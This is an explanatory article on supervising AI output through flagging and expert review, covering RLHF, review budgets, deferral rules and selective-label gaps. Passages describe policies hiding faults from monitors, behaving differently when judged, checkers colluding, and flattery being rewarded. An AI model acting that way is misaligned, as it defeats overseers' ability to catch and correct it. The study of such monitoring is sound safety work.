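# AI control through expert review: flagging suspicious outputs and training on the verdicts

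## What the scheme is and what it assumes

AI control through expert review is a way of supervising an AI system that produces more work than people can check. A program scores every output and flags those most likely to be bad. Human experts examine the flagged outputs, alone or with the help of another AI. Their decisions stop the bad outputs and are also used to train the system. The scheme combines two existing practices. Payment companies score card transactions for fraud and send the riskiest to investigators, and AI developers have trained language models on human ratings since at least 2019.

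### One code change, from submission to training

A software company might ask an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) to fix a bug. The agent writes code, runs tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm), and submits the change to be added to the company's code base. The model that does this work, which the company is also training, is called the *policy*.

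Next the *flagger*, a model or a simple rule, scores the change for how suspicious it looks. The flagger must use little compute because it runs on every output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes a similar cascade. A system that uses little compute misses few bad outputs but raises many false alarms, and it passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable checkers that take more resources to run. Here the more capable checker is a human expert. The company's *review budget* is the number of outputs it can have experts review, or the hours of expert time it can use.

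Suppose the change scores high and an expert opens it. The discussion under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a 2024 essay by the AI safety researcher Shlegeris, works through this case. The reviewer has to rate how good the change is and decide whether it does active harm, for instance by opening a security hole. To do this, the reviewer needs some understanding of the surrounding code, the tests the agent added and the change's purpose, and may also read the record of the agent's steps. The reviewer doesn't need to know the best possible fix.

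The reviewer returns a *verdict*, which can be a label, a score, a written criticism or a correction. If the verdict is good, the change goes in. If it is bad, the change stays out. Either way, the company keeps the verdict and trains the policy on it. Changes with low suspicion scores go in without an expert having read them. Blocking a change is easy in this example because the old code can usually stay where it is. It is harder in other settings, such as Shah and colleagues' case of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where somebody must supply another action if the planned one is blocked.

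### How a verdict becomes training

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that turns situations into actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the text it produces next, which it draws from many possibilities with different probabilities. A *reward* is a number that scores an output, with better work scoring higher. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs that each get a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more probable.

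The rules of chess determine the reward, but nobody can write down such a rule for good legal advice or a well-made code change, so developers ask people. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent AI research. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, since judging an answer is usually quicker and cheaper than writing one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the original model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's predictions as rewards. The reward model lets developers use a small number of human judgments to train on a very large number of outputs that no human has seen.

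As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, to turn preferences into numbers. It gives each answer a hidden score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

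In expert review, the flagger selects suspicious outputs for experts to judge, whereas in ordinary RLHF the developers can show raters any sample of outputs. The experts' verdicts therefore cover a skewed sample.

### Protection now and better behaviour later

Expert verdicts are used to stop bad outputs and, through training, to improve later ones. These two uses call for reviewing different cases. To prevent harm, experts should spend their time on the outputs most likely to cause it, however obvious the fault. But training on an obvious fault adds little if the reward model would have scored the output badly anyway. Training gains more from cases where the right verdict is in doubt, and it also needs a fair number of ordinary good outputs for comparison.

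In card fraud detection, choosing cases to catch fraud can conflict sharply with choosing them to train the detector. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) uses 12 million transactions over 60 days, or roughly 200,000 a day, when investigators could check only 100 cards a day. Each check supplied a training example as well as a chance to catch fraud. Across the whole data set, 0.13% of cards were fraudulent. The share was 61.9% among cards to which the detector gave a risk score above 0.99, but only 0.35% among those it was least sure about, with scores between 0.49 and 0.51.

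Carcillo and colleagues tried diverting 5 of the 100 daily checks to exploration. Random exploration did significantly worse than always checking the riskiest transactions, and checking uncertain cases did no better. They then took 1,000 random transactions a day that nobody had investigated and labelled them all genuine, which took no expert time and improved the precision of the top hundred alerts by 5.84%. This method relies on fraud being so rare that the label is almost always right. A policy with common faults, or with faults that the flagger regularly misses, would not get the same benefit, because the unseen faults would enter training as examples of good work.

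Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* (2021) says that teaching is enough, without any protection, when the stakes are low, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, T the number of decisions, and k the number of decisions made before the policy has learned from a given output. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Meeting this goal would make the average loss per decision shrink towards zero as T grows, because √T grows more slowly than T.

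This bound depends heavily on the delay, k. Ignoring the constant, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 100ρ when k = 1, or 1% of the worst possible loss. When k = 100, the bound is 10,000ρ, which is the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The argument also assumes that the training objective is right, which here means that the verdicts are correct. Mathematicians can prove the bound only for convex problems, a class that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks, on heuristic grounds.

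A clumsy variable name is low-stakes, but if a change would wipe the customer database, an expert has to see it before it goes in, because retraining afterward can't restore the data. Decisions that are each low-stakes can still add up to harm. *Low stakes alignment* describes a world that deteriorates through many tiny changes, none of which people understand, and blocking single outputs does little to prevent that.

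### Control, alignment and oversight

In AI safety, *control* means safeguards designed to hold even if the model works against them. *Alignment* means getting the model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Shah and colleagues treat alignment as the first line of defence and control as the second, in case alignment fails. *Oversight* is the judging that both depend on. Much of the research on it is called *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a weaker system reliably supervising a stronger one.

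Expert review belongs to all three, since blocking the code change is control, training on the verdict is alignment, and reaching the right verdict is oversight. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping the monitor's signal out of training, because a policy trained against it may learn to hide a fault instead of dropping it, but they also want developers to investigate the failures that monitoring finds and feed the results back into training. These recommendations are compatible if the expert's verdict is used in training and the flagger's score is not. Even then, the flagger has some influence on training, because it determines which outputs get a verdict.

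Writers on governance use "control" and "oversight" differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as action before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight, in their usage, is either policy and management or later work to detect and repair failures. By these definitions, a review that holds up a code change is control even if the model is perfectly cooperative. They also question the kind of review in the running example, arguing that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful because often even the software's developers do not understand what a change will do.

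### Too hard to judge, or too many to judge

Whether that doubt defeats the scheme depends on how much time the reviewer has. Shlegeris observes that people discussing scalable oversight mostly imagine an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans can't understand. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a human could eventually understand, but only by spending far more time on it than anyone could spend on every action.

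Two examples from Shah and colleagues illustrate the distinction. A human overseer may have no way to assess the quality of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Expert lawyers could check a legal contract several thousand pages long, but it would take them a very long time, and an AI that points to a suspect clause could cut the job to a few lines. Selective review suits tasks like the contract, but it does little for a move that no reviewer could judge even with a month to study it, because the expert would only be guessing.

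Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since checking some of them would take more than an AI project's whole budget. He thinks it matters in practice because he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than humans. It seems implausible to him that such a model's dangerous action would escape a review that used the entire budget, but it could easily escape the twenty minutes of review it actually gets. His forecast may be wrong, and extra review time helps less the smarter the model is relative to the reviewer.

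The time experts can spend on each output depends on how many verdicts training needs, which Shlegeris considers an open and very important question. A thousand hours of expert time is enough for 10,000 verdicts at six minutes each, or 100 verdicts at ten hours each. If larger models learn more from each example, it may be better to collect far fewer verdicts than developers do now and take far more care over each one.

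He also separates two ways in which review of a given quality can fall short. The budget may yield too few verdicts (low throughput), or the verdicts may arrive too late (high latency). Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but does not shorten a ten-hour review. Late verdicts do harm even in a purely protective scheme, because agents sit idle while they wait for permission. They also make training worse. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences collected beforehand, from online RLHF, in which developers keep collecting preferences during training. Expert review is meant to be online, but a verdict that arrives three versions late describes the behaviour of an outdated policy, which makes the scheme more like offline RLHF. The delay is also the k in Christiano's bound. Fraud detection has the same problem. Carcillo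 and colleagues combined a detector trained on old transactions with another trained only on recent investigations, and considered the recent part very important for keeping up as fraud changed.

### Scoring a weak supervisor against a strong one

*Sandwiching* is an experimental design for testing whether reviewers judge well when nobody more expert is available to check them. Researchers pick a task at which a model is already more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique they like but no help from the experts. Experts score the result at the end. The smaller the gap between what the non-experts achieved and what expert supervision achieves, the better the technique. Bowman and colleagues give the hypothetical example of people with no medical training trying to get a language model to give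 only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

In the full design, the non-experts work until they are convinced that the model behaves well. The experts then tell them whether it does, and the researchers revise the technique and start again. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, because when a model surpasses all experts, nobody will be able to check the result for its supervisor.

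The first experiment by Bowman and colleagues was much simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a long story that they had only five minutes to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. An answer key stood in for the experts, and nobody retrained the model. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from four people per task and 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task as too expert for the role, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, against 57% and 49% for the others.

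More recent work has moved to tasks closer to the code change. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the weak supervisor is a user who lacks the software expertise to fully specify what they want or check what they get. An expert who took no part in the work then rates how well the final document matches the user's intent. Because the expert sets the standard, such designs can show how far a reviewer falls below an expert but not where the expert is wrong.

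### What has to be true for the scheme to work

The flagger has to score bad outputs above good ones, or the experts will spend their time on the wrong cases. Card fraud detection suggests that a flagger can do this very well. But a stolen card leaves traces in spending patterns, and it is less clear what trace a subtle security hole leaves in otherwise clean code. A capable policy may also behave differently because it is being judged. Shah and colleagues call this difficulty atypical for AI systems, which often rely on their surroundings staying the same.

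The scheme assumes that reviewers judge correctly. Shah and colleagues list several human biases that could distort ratings, such as favouring answers that match the rater's own beliefs, which rewards models for flattery. A wrong verdict does more harm here than in a scheme that only blocks outputs, because the fault gets through and training then rewards the model for it.

Training has to generalise from the few outputs with verdicts to the many without. Shah and colleagues cite a somewhat encouraging result, in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples went a long way towards teaching a model to follow instructions. However, models follow instructions routinely, whereas the flagger is meant to find rare failures. Shah and colleagues expect a limited amount of expensive oversight to be enough for the average case, but not necessarily for rare failures.

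Finally, the checker has to be independent of the policy it checks. A flagger or AI assistant built from the same model as the policy may share its blind spots. It may also let the policy's faults through on purpose, which is a form of *collusion*, or cooperation between parties with opposing roles. Shah and colleagues identify collusion as a key risk that remains even when an AI judge can do nothing except judge. The independence assumption is hardest to meet in self-play, where one model takes both sides of a training game and so checks itself.

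## Choosing which outputs to review

A software team that receives 1,000 AI-written code changes a day and spends 20 minutes reviewing each one needs about 333 hours of expert time a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, states that review can keep up only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time one review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. A team with only 60 hours can review 18% of the changes properly or give every change less than four minutes. Hiring and better tools increase the reviewer time available, but the number of outputs can grow much faster.

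Code reviewers at Meta are already falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents accounting for over 80% of the increase. The changes also got longer. A smaller share was reviewed within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

### Four ways to rank outputs

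A flagger can rank outputs by the *probability of a fault* or by *expected harm*, which is that probability multiplied by the damage the fault would do. It can also rank them by its own *uncertainty*, which is greatest when it puts the probability of a fault at 50%, or by the *expected gain from a review*, which is the harm a review would prevent on average. In the invented example below, each criterion ranks a different code change first, and any change that isn't reviewed is merged.

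| Code change | Probability of fault | Harm if faulty | Expected harm | Chance a reviewer catches the fault | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page text | 90% | $100 | $90 | 95% | $86 |
| Report layout | 50% | $400 | $200 | 90% | $180 |
| Payment rounding | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 | 80% | $3,200 |
| Database migration | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 | 5% | $500 |

If the team has time for one review, the payment change is the best use of it. Ranking by probability would instead select the help page, where a fault is almost certain but hardly matters. Ranking by uncertainty would select the report layout, where a review may help train the flagger but would save only $180. Ranking by expected harm would select the database migration, but a reviewer has only a 1 in 20 chance of spotting that fault in the time allowed.

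Expected gain is the right criterion for preventing harm, but it needs three estimates, while the first criterion needs only one. The hardest to get is probably the estimate of how well reviewers catch each kind of fault. The migration can still be dangerous when its expected gain is low, but a short review is then the wrong safeguard, and the team needs a longer review or a backup.

The flagger may give a change a 50% chance of being bad because it has seen thousands of similar changes and half were bad, or because it has never seen anything like it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) bases its model of review on this distinction. More data removes only the second kind of uncertainty. In the first, the features the flagger uses don't separate good cases from bad ones, so only someone who looks at the case itself can tell. A review protects against bad changes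 in both situations, but in the second it also improves the flagger's later scores.

### When bad outputs are rare

Suppose a policy produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. The flagger catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 80 bad outputs and 9,999 good ones, or 10,079 in total. Only 0.8% of the flagged outputs are bad, because good outputs outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to 1. For half of the flagged outputs to be bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12,500.

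If experts have time to review 500 outputs and pick them at random from the flagged set, they find about four bad ones (500 × 80 / 10,079). That is about 80 times as many as they would find by picking from the whole million, but they still miss about 96 of the 100 bad outputs.

Drawing at random from the flagged set ignores the scores, so an output that barely crossed the threshold is as likely to get a review as the most suspicious one. How much it helps to review the highest-scoring outputs first depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to produce the error rates above. The 500 highest-scoring outputs then contain about 44 bad ones, eleven times as many as a random draw of 500 from the flagged set.

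That assumption may be optimistic, because the result depends on the most extreme scores among nearly a million good outputs, and real scores may not follow a bell curve that far from the average. If 500 harmless changes share a feature that triggers the flagger, such as code that handles passwords, they can fill the whole review list.

A second checker could also do the ranking. It runs on only 10,079 outputs, so it can use about 100 times as much compute per output as the first flagger for the same total compute. If it keeps 90% of the bad outputs and clears 97% of the good ones, 372 outputs remain, 72 of them bad, and the experts can review all 372. These rates are plausible only if the second checker's mistakes are largely unrelated to the first flagger's, which is unlikely if both come from the same model.

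The company must also decide what to do with flagged outputs that no expert reviews. Holding back all 10,079 would stop 80 of the 100 bad outputs, but it would also stop 125 good outputs for each bad one. That might be acceptable for changes to a payment system, where the old code can stay in place, but not for replies to customers who are waiting.

The ranking also depends on what happens to outputs that no expert reviews. If they go through by default, experts should start with the outputs where a review prevents the most harm. If the company automatically blocks the most suspicious outputs, reviewing those can only release good work that was wrongly blocked, and experts may do more good by reviewing outputs near the blocking threshold.

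### How well real flags concentrate faults

In the card fraud data that Carcillo and colleagues studied, fraud was nearly 500 times as common among the highest-scoring cards as among all cards. For Meta's Diff Risk Score, a model that predicts how likely a code change is to cause a production incident, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then six times as likely as the average change to cause one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because when a tenth of all changes are flagged, the incident rate among them can be at most ten times the average, whereas the top fraud scores cover a very small group.

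Meta also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. An automated system called RADAR combines the score with fixed rules, tests and a language model that reads the code. By default, a change written by a human can skip review only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. The limit is 20% for automated coding tasks, and 50% for approved tasks with a strong safety record.

RADAR has accepted more than 331,000 changes. These cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers revert them a third as often. RADAR handles the changes that already looked safest, so its rates would probably be lower even if its own checks added nothing. The figures are therefore better evidence that the ranking works than that the automated review does.

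OpenAI has used signs of a user's worsening mood to flag ChatGPT conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how reasoning models search past conversations for these signs, look for anything ChatGPT did wrong that might explain them, and group the faults by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

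Conversations with worsening user sentiment are about twice as likely to contain a violation, which is a weak signal for filling a short review list. If 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with worsening sentiment would. But user reactions can expose faults that are hard to see in the output alone. One user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, with no confirmation step or backup. The fault became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported losing all their data.

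A user's sentiment usually worsens too late to protect that user, so this signal is more useful for choosing cases to study and train on than for blocking outputs. It will also tend to miss faults that people enjoy, such as flattery. Sheahan treats sentiment only as a guide to where to look, not as something to optimise.

The same work is relevant to ranking outputs by expected harm, which requires an estimate of severity. OpenAI had its models rate the severity of each fault from 0 to 7 and compared the ratings with labels from human experts. GPT-5's ratings matched the experts' labels more closely than the older o3's did, and o3's matched more closely than those of the still older o1.

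### The best choice for a fixed budget

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove a rule for choosing when to consult an expert under a budget. For an output x, let Δ(x) be the expected loss without the expert's input minus the expected loss with it. Let β be the share of outputs the budget covers. The best rule is to ask the expert whenever

Δ(x) > τ,

where τ is the smallest number, zero or above, that Δ exceeds for at most a share β of outputs. In other words, τ is the (1 − β) quantile of the expected gain, unless that quantile is negative. With 500 reviews for 1,000,000 outputs, β is 0.05% and τ is the 99.95th percentile. If fewer than 500 outputs would benefit from a review, τ is zero and part of the budget goes unused.

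When all reviews take equally long, reviewing the outputs with the largest expected gains minimizes the expected total loss. If a reviewed output had a smaller expected gain than an unreviewed one, swapping them would reduce that loss without adding review time. When review times differ, ranking outputs by expected gain per hour is a reasonable shortcut, but finding the exact best set is a knapsack problem, the standard problem of fitting the most value into a limited space.

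Chow studied this rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, with a fixed penalty for each refusal. The best strategy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares this with two other formulations. One fixes the acceptable error rate among the answered cases and answers as many as possible. The other fixes the share of cases to answer and minimises errors among them.

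All three lead to the same strategy of ranking cases by expected loss and reviewing those above a threshold. A company that puts a price on expert time and a company that sets a daily quota of reviews can therefore use the same ranking with different cut-offs.

Chow's rule gives the same penalty every time the classifier declines a case, as if the expert were equally good at all of them. *Learning to defer* drops this assumption and trains the system to account for the expert's strengths and weaknesses. In the experiments in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the idea, models that learned to defer were more accurate at each rate of deferral than models that only learned to reject.

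Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, show the benefit with retinal photographs that doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and an algorithm on about 4%. Assigning each case to whichever was likely to do better, and having doctors spend the time saved on their remaining cases, cut the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the cases but did far worse than its average on a small group, so its average error rate did not show where doctors could help.

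Raghu and colleagues also let the amount of human effort vary from case to case, which matters for faults that a short review would miss. Suppose reviewing the database migration for ten times as long raises the chance of catching the fault from 5% to 60%. The expected gain rises from $500 to $6,000, or from $500 to $600 per unit of review time. The longer review is therefore a better use of time, although you couldn't tell this from a ranking based on short reviews.

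The direct predecessor of the 2025 rule comes from Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. They prove that for any fixed model and any limit on human work, the best choice is to set a threshold on the difference between the model's expected loss and the human's on each case. They also show that the calculation has to include how much experts disagree on each case, because replacing divided experts with their average opinion gives the wrong estimate of human error.

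Nobody can apply these rules exactly, because the losses depend on the right answer, which is unknown when the choice is made. Okati and colleagues therefore train another model to predict which cases the ideal rule would send to a human. The proofs show what a flagger should estimate, but they don't guarantee that its estimates will be accurate.

Learning to defer also chooses between the model's answer and the expert's, which can discard useful information from the other. Pugnana and colleagues construct a task with four possible answers in which the model gets one clue and the expert gets another. Each alone is right half the time, and no way of choosing between them does better, but a system that combines the clues is always right. Their rule therefore compares the model alone with the model plus the expert's input.

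In a test on about 4,400 chest X-rays, with experts simulated from real doctors' readings, the approach did not help when the expert supplied only a label. When the expert also supplied probabilities for each condition, accuracy rose by up to about 5% over ordinary deferral. That gain came when the system consulted the expert on 90% of cases, far more than scarce experts could review.

### When finding a fault is not enough

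A reviewer may recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to correct it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by ranking answers by their review value, r × c × h / q. Here r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily the available evidence allows a correction, h is the severity, and q is the cost of the review.

They tested it on 720 answers built from public datasets of financial questions and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained one of five controlled types of error. A changed number is easy to correct from the source table, so it gets c = 1. A claim that overstates its scope gets c = 0.09, because the evidence may not determine a single correct wording.

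With a budget of 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. However, the evidence was sufficient to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. After correction, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking.

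The pattern also held when errors were less common, with 5% of answers wrong and a budget covering 20% of all answers. The two rankings missed almost the same share of errors, 15.5% and 15.6%, but after correction, 63.2% of errors remained under the risk ranking and 55.1% under the review-value ranking.

A weakness of this evidence is that Park and colleagues set c by hand for each type of error, and the type also largely determined whether an error counted as correctable. When they raised the two numbers that make up c by 0.2 each, the advantage disappeared. The ranking also increased the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity, from 54.9% to 66.8%.

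The study also leaves out the benefit of withholding a wrong answer, which is important in expert review. A reviewer who spots a security hole can reject the code change without knowing how to repair it, so c should here stand for the chance that the reviewer recognises the fault. Ranking outputs by ease of repair would direct experts towards simple mistakes and away from some of the faults they most need to stop.

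A review can also be wasted because the verdict doesn't change what the company does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure this with a quantity they call *boundary regret*. Suppose the company takes the best action according to the model's estimate, and then an expert's verdict changes the estimate. Boundary regret is how much worse the original action is than the best available action under the new estimate, so it is zero if the original action is still best. They prove that the average boundary regret over all possible verdicts equals the value of consulting the expert.

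For example, suppose that releasing a bad code change does five times as much harm as blocking a good one. The company should then block any change with more than a 1 in 6 chance of being bad. If the flagger gives a change a 2% chance of being bad, and the worst verdict from a short review would raise that to 10%, the company will release the change whatever the reviewer finds. The review may help with training, but it cannot prevent any harm from this change.

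Shah, Mandal and Azhar tested the idea with 500 chest X-rays, an AI classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist judged five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. The researchers treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the right answer. They kept the images, model and readings the same and changed only the relative value of the two kinds of correct decision, which moved the probability above which the system should act as if the patient had the condition.

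With that threshold at 1/2, readings that improved the predictions more also tended to be more valuable for the decision, with an average correlation of +0.48. With the threshold at 1/6, there was almost no correlation (−0.05). With the threshold at 5/6, 18 of the 25 combinations had no case in which a reading would have changed the best action. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, 97.4% of the readings had no value for the decision.

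They then let the system consult the radiologist on a limited share of cases. The table shows the average gain in reward over no review when the limit was 10% of cases.

| Ranking | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 1/6 | Threshold 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.0883 | 0.0999 | 0.0025 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.0743 | 0.0965 | 0.0031 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.0743 | 0.0768 | 0.0000 |
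| Information the reader adds | 0.0455 | 0.0610 | 0.0000 |
| Random | 0.0392 | 0.0534 | 0.0007 |

Ranking by uncertainty is the same as ranking by closeness to the threshold when the threshold is 1/2, but it does worse when one kind of error is worse than the other. When the threshold is 1/6, ranking by closeness does nearly as well as ranking by boundary regret, and it doesn't need a model of how the reviewer will respond. A company that knows little about its reviewers could therefore start by ranking outputs by closeness.

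Choosing outputs by their closeness to the threshold may work less well for very rare faults, because almost every output lies far below any sensible threshold. A review can then change the decision only if the verdict is nearly conclusive, for example if an expert demonstrates a working attack on the new code. The flagger has to estimate which outputs might produce such a verdict, which closeness to the threshold does not measure.

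### Experts with a queue

The rules so far treat the budget as a fixed number of reviews, but in practice outputs arrive unevenly, and each one sent to an expert delays those behind it. Content moderation is an extreme case. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

Platforms commonly set two thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. They remove posts above the upper threshold, keep those below the lower one, and send the rest to a human reviewer. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores how much posts of the same type vary. A type that looks mild on average but includes some very harmful posts may deserve review more than a borderline type whose posts are all alike. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for the review backlog.

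Their alternative sends a post to review when the review could avoid more loss than the resulting delay would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. With only AI or only humans, the average excess loss grows at least in proportion to ℓ, the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, it grows only with √ℓ for a fixed number of post types.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with language models. For each question, the system can release the model's answer or send the question to an expert. The best policy is to send the question when the answer's chance of being right is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows.

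In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert completes a review in 35% of rounds. The best policy sends an answer to the expert only if its chance of being right is below a threshold, which is never higher than 1 − (0.25 + 0.65 × 0.03 / 0.35), or about 0.69. An answer with a 75% chance of being right therefore never goes to the expert, even when the expert is idle. When eight questions are waiting, the queue is full and every new answer goes out unchecked.

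That is tolerable for exam questions, where every error counts the same, but it would be reckless for a code change that might wipe a database. A company would need to reserve places in the review queue for such changes or hold them until someone can review them.

The system also has to estimate how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy, and it gets feedback only on the answers it sends to the expert. If a few early reviews make one kind of answer look more reliable than it is, a system that relies on its running average of accuracy may stop sending those answers and never correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so kinds of answers with few reviews are more likely to go to the expert.

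They tested this with two small Qwen language models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. Confidence was a fairly good guide to correctness in mathematics, but on the medical questions even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. On those questions, a system that treated the confidence score as the actual probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best learning method.

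Lykouris and Weng address the same lack of feedback by prioritizing some posts whose labels would improve later decisions. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time, so that learning doesn't take too much review time away from protection. The limit seems sensible because exploration brought no improvement in the card fraud results.

Learning where to send experts doesn't always reduce their work by much. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) compares a method that learns which tasks most need human labels with one that spreads the labels evenly. The learning method reached the same accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks and more than 2,000 respondents. The study used labels to correct estimates, not to find rare faults, so the reduction in expert review could be larger or smaller.

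The queueing model of Saketos and colleagues also assumes that the expert is always right and that the AI model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Neither assumption is safe for a policy in training. For example, an update may make the policy less reliable on a kind of code change it handled well last month. If the flagger still scores those changes as safe, no expert will see them unless the company also runs random audits.

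## Measuring what the flagging misses

If experts review only flagged outputs, a company can count the flagger's false alarms but not the bad outputs it misses. In the earlier example of a million outputs, the flagger missed 20 of the 100 bad ones. Nobody reviewed those 20, so the company's records would be the same if the flagger had missed 2,000.

This is the *selective labels* problem: earlier decisions determine which cases get a label, meaning a known right answer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues and describes meeting the problem at a microlending company that was exploring whether machine learning could improve its loan officers' decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but there were no such records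 when an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

Without further assumptions, the only way to account for refused loan applicants is to calculate the result twice, once as if all of them would have defaulted and once as if all would have repaid. This gives a useful range when few applicants were refused. But if experts review only 1% of a policy's outputs, the same calculation puts the overall fault rate anywhere from almost 0% to about 99%.

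Flagging outputs on which two AI systems disagree leaves a similar gap. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two procedures for producing final answers in 48 reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. Rechecking only the five reports on which the procedures disagreed proved that both got the same number right across all 48. Recomputing all 48 showed that this number was only eight. The procedures were therefore both wrong on at least 35 of the 43 reports on which they agreed, and a flagger that looked for disagreement would have sent none of those to an expert.

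### How retraining can widen the gap

Companies also retrain the flagger on the verdicts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an example with only two kinds of case to prove that this can take a model as far as possible from the right answer. Applied to expert review, the example has 90% of outputs of a common kind and 10% of a rare kind, all of them bad. The flagger has one adjustable number, between 0 and some maximum. At 0, it gives both kinds a 50% chance of being bad. Raising the number raises its estimate for the rare kind and lowers its estimate for the common kind.

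Whenever the number is above 0, experts see only outputs of the rare kind. These are all bad, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum, where the flagger is most confident that the common kind is good. If experts had judged all outputs, retraining would have set the number to 0.

The example depends on a very rigid model, in which a higher estimate for one kind forces a lower estimate for the other. A more flexible flagger would have no evidence about the common kind, so its estimate would depend on its starting estimate. That is still enough to keep a mistake in place. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that if a fixed threshold wrongly excludes some group of cases, a new threshold rule that still excludes them can look optimal on the data collected. The excluded cases never appear in those data, so leaving them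 out doesn't lower the rule's measured performance. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend rules with some randomness, which give every kind of case a chance of selection.

Valdrighi and colleagues keep the fixed threshold and retrain the model assuming the worst about unlabelled cases, within limits set by what is known about them. This bounds how far each retraining step can be from the result with full labels. The bound is tighter when fewer cases lack labels and the limits are narrower. It would be very loose for a company that reviews 1% of its outputs and knows little about the rest.

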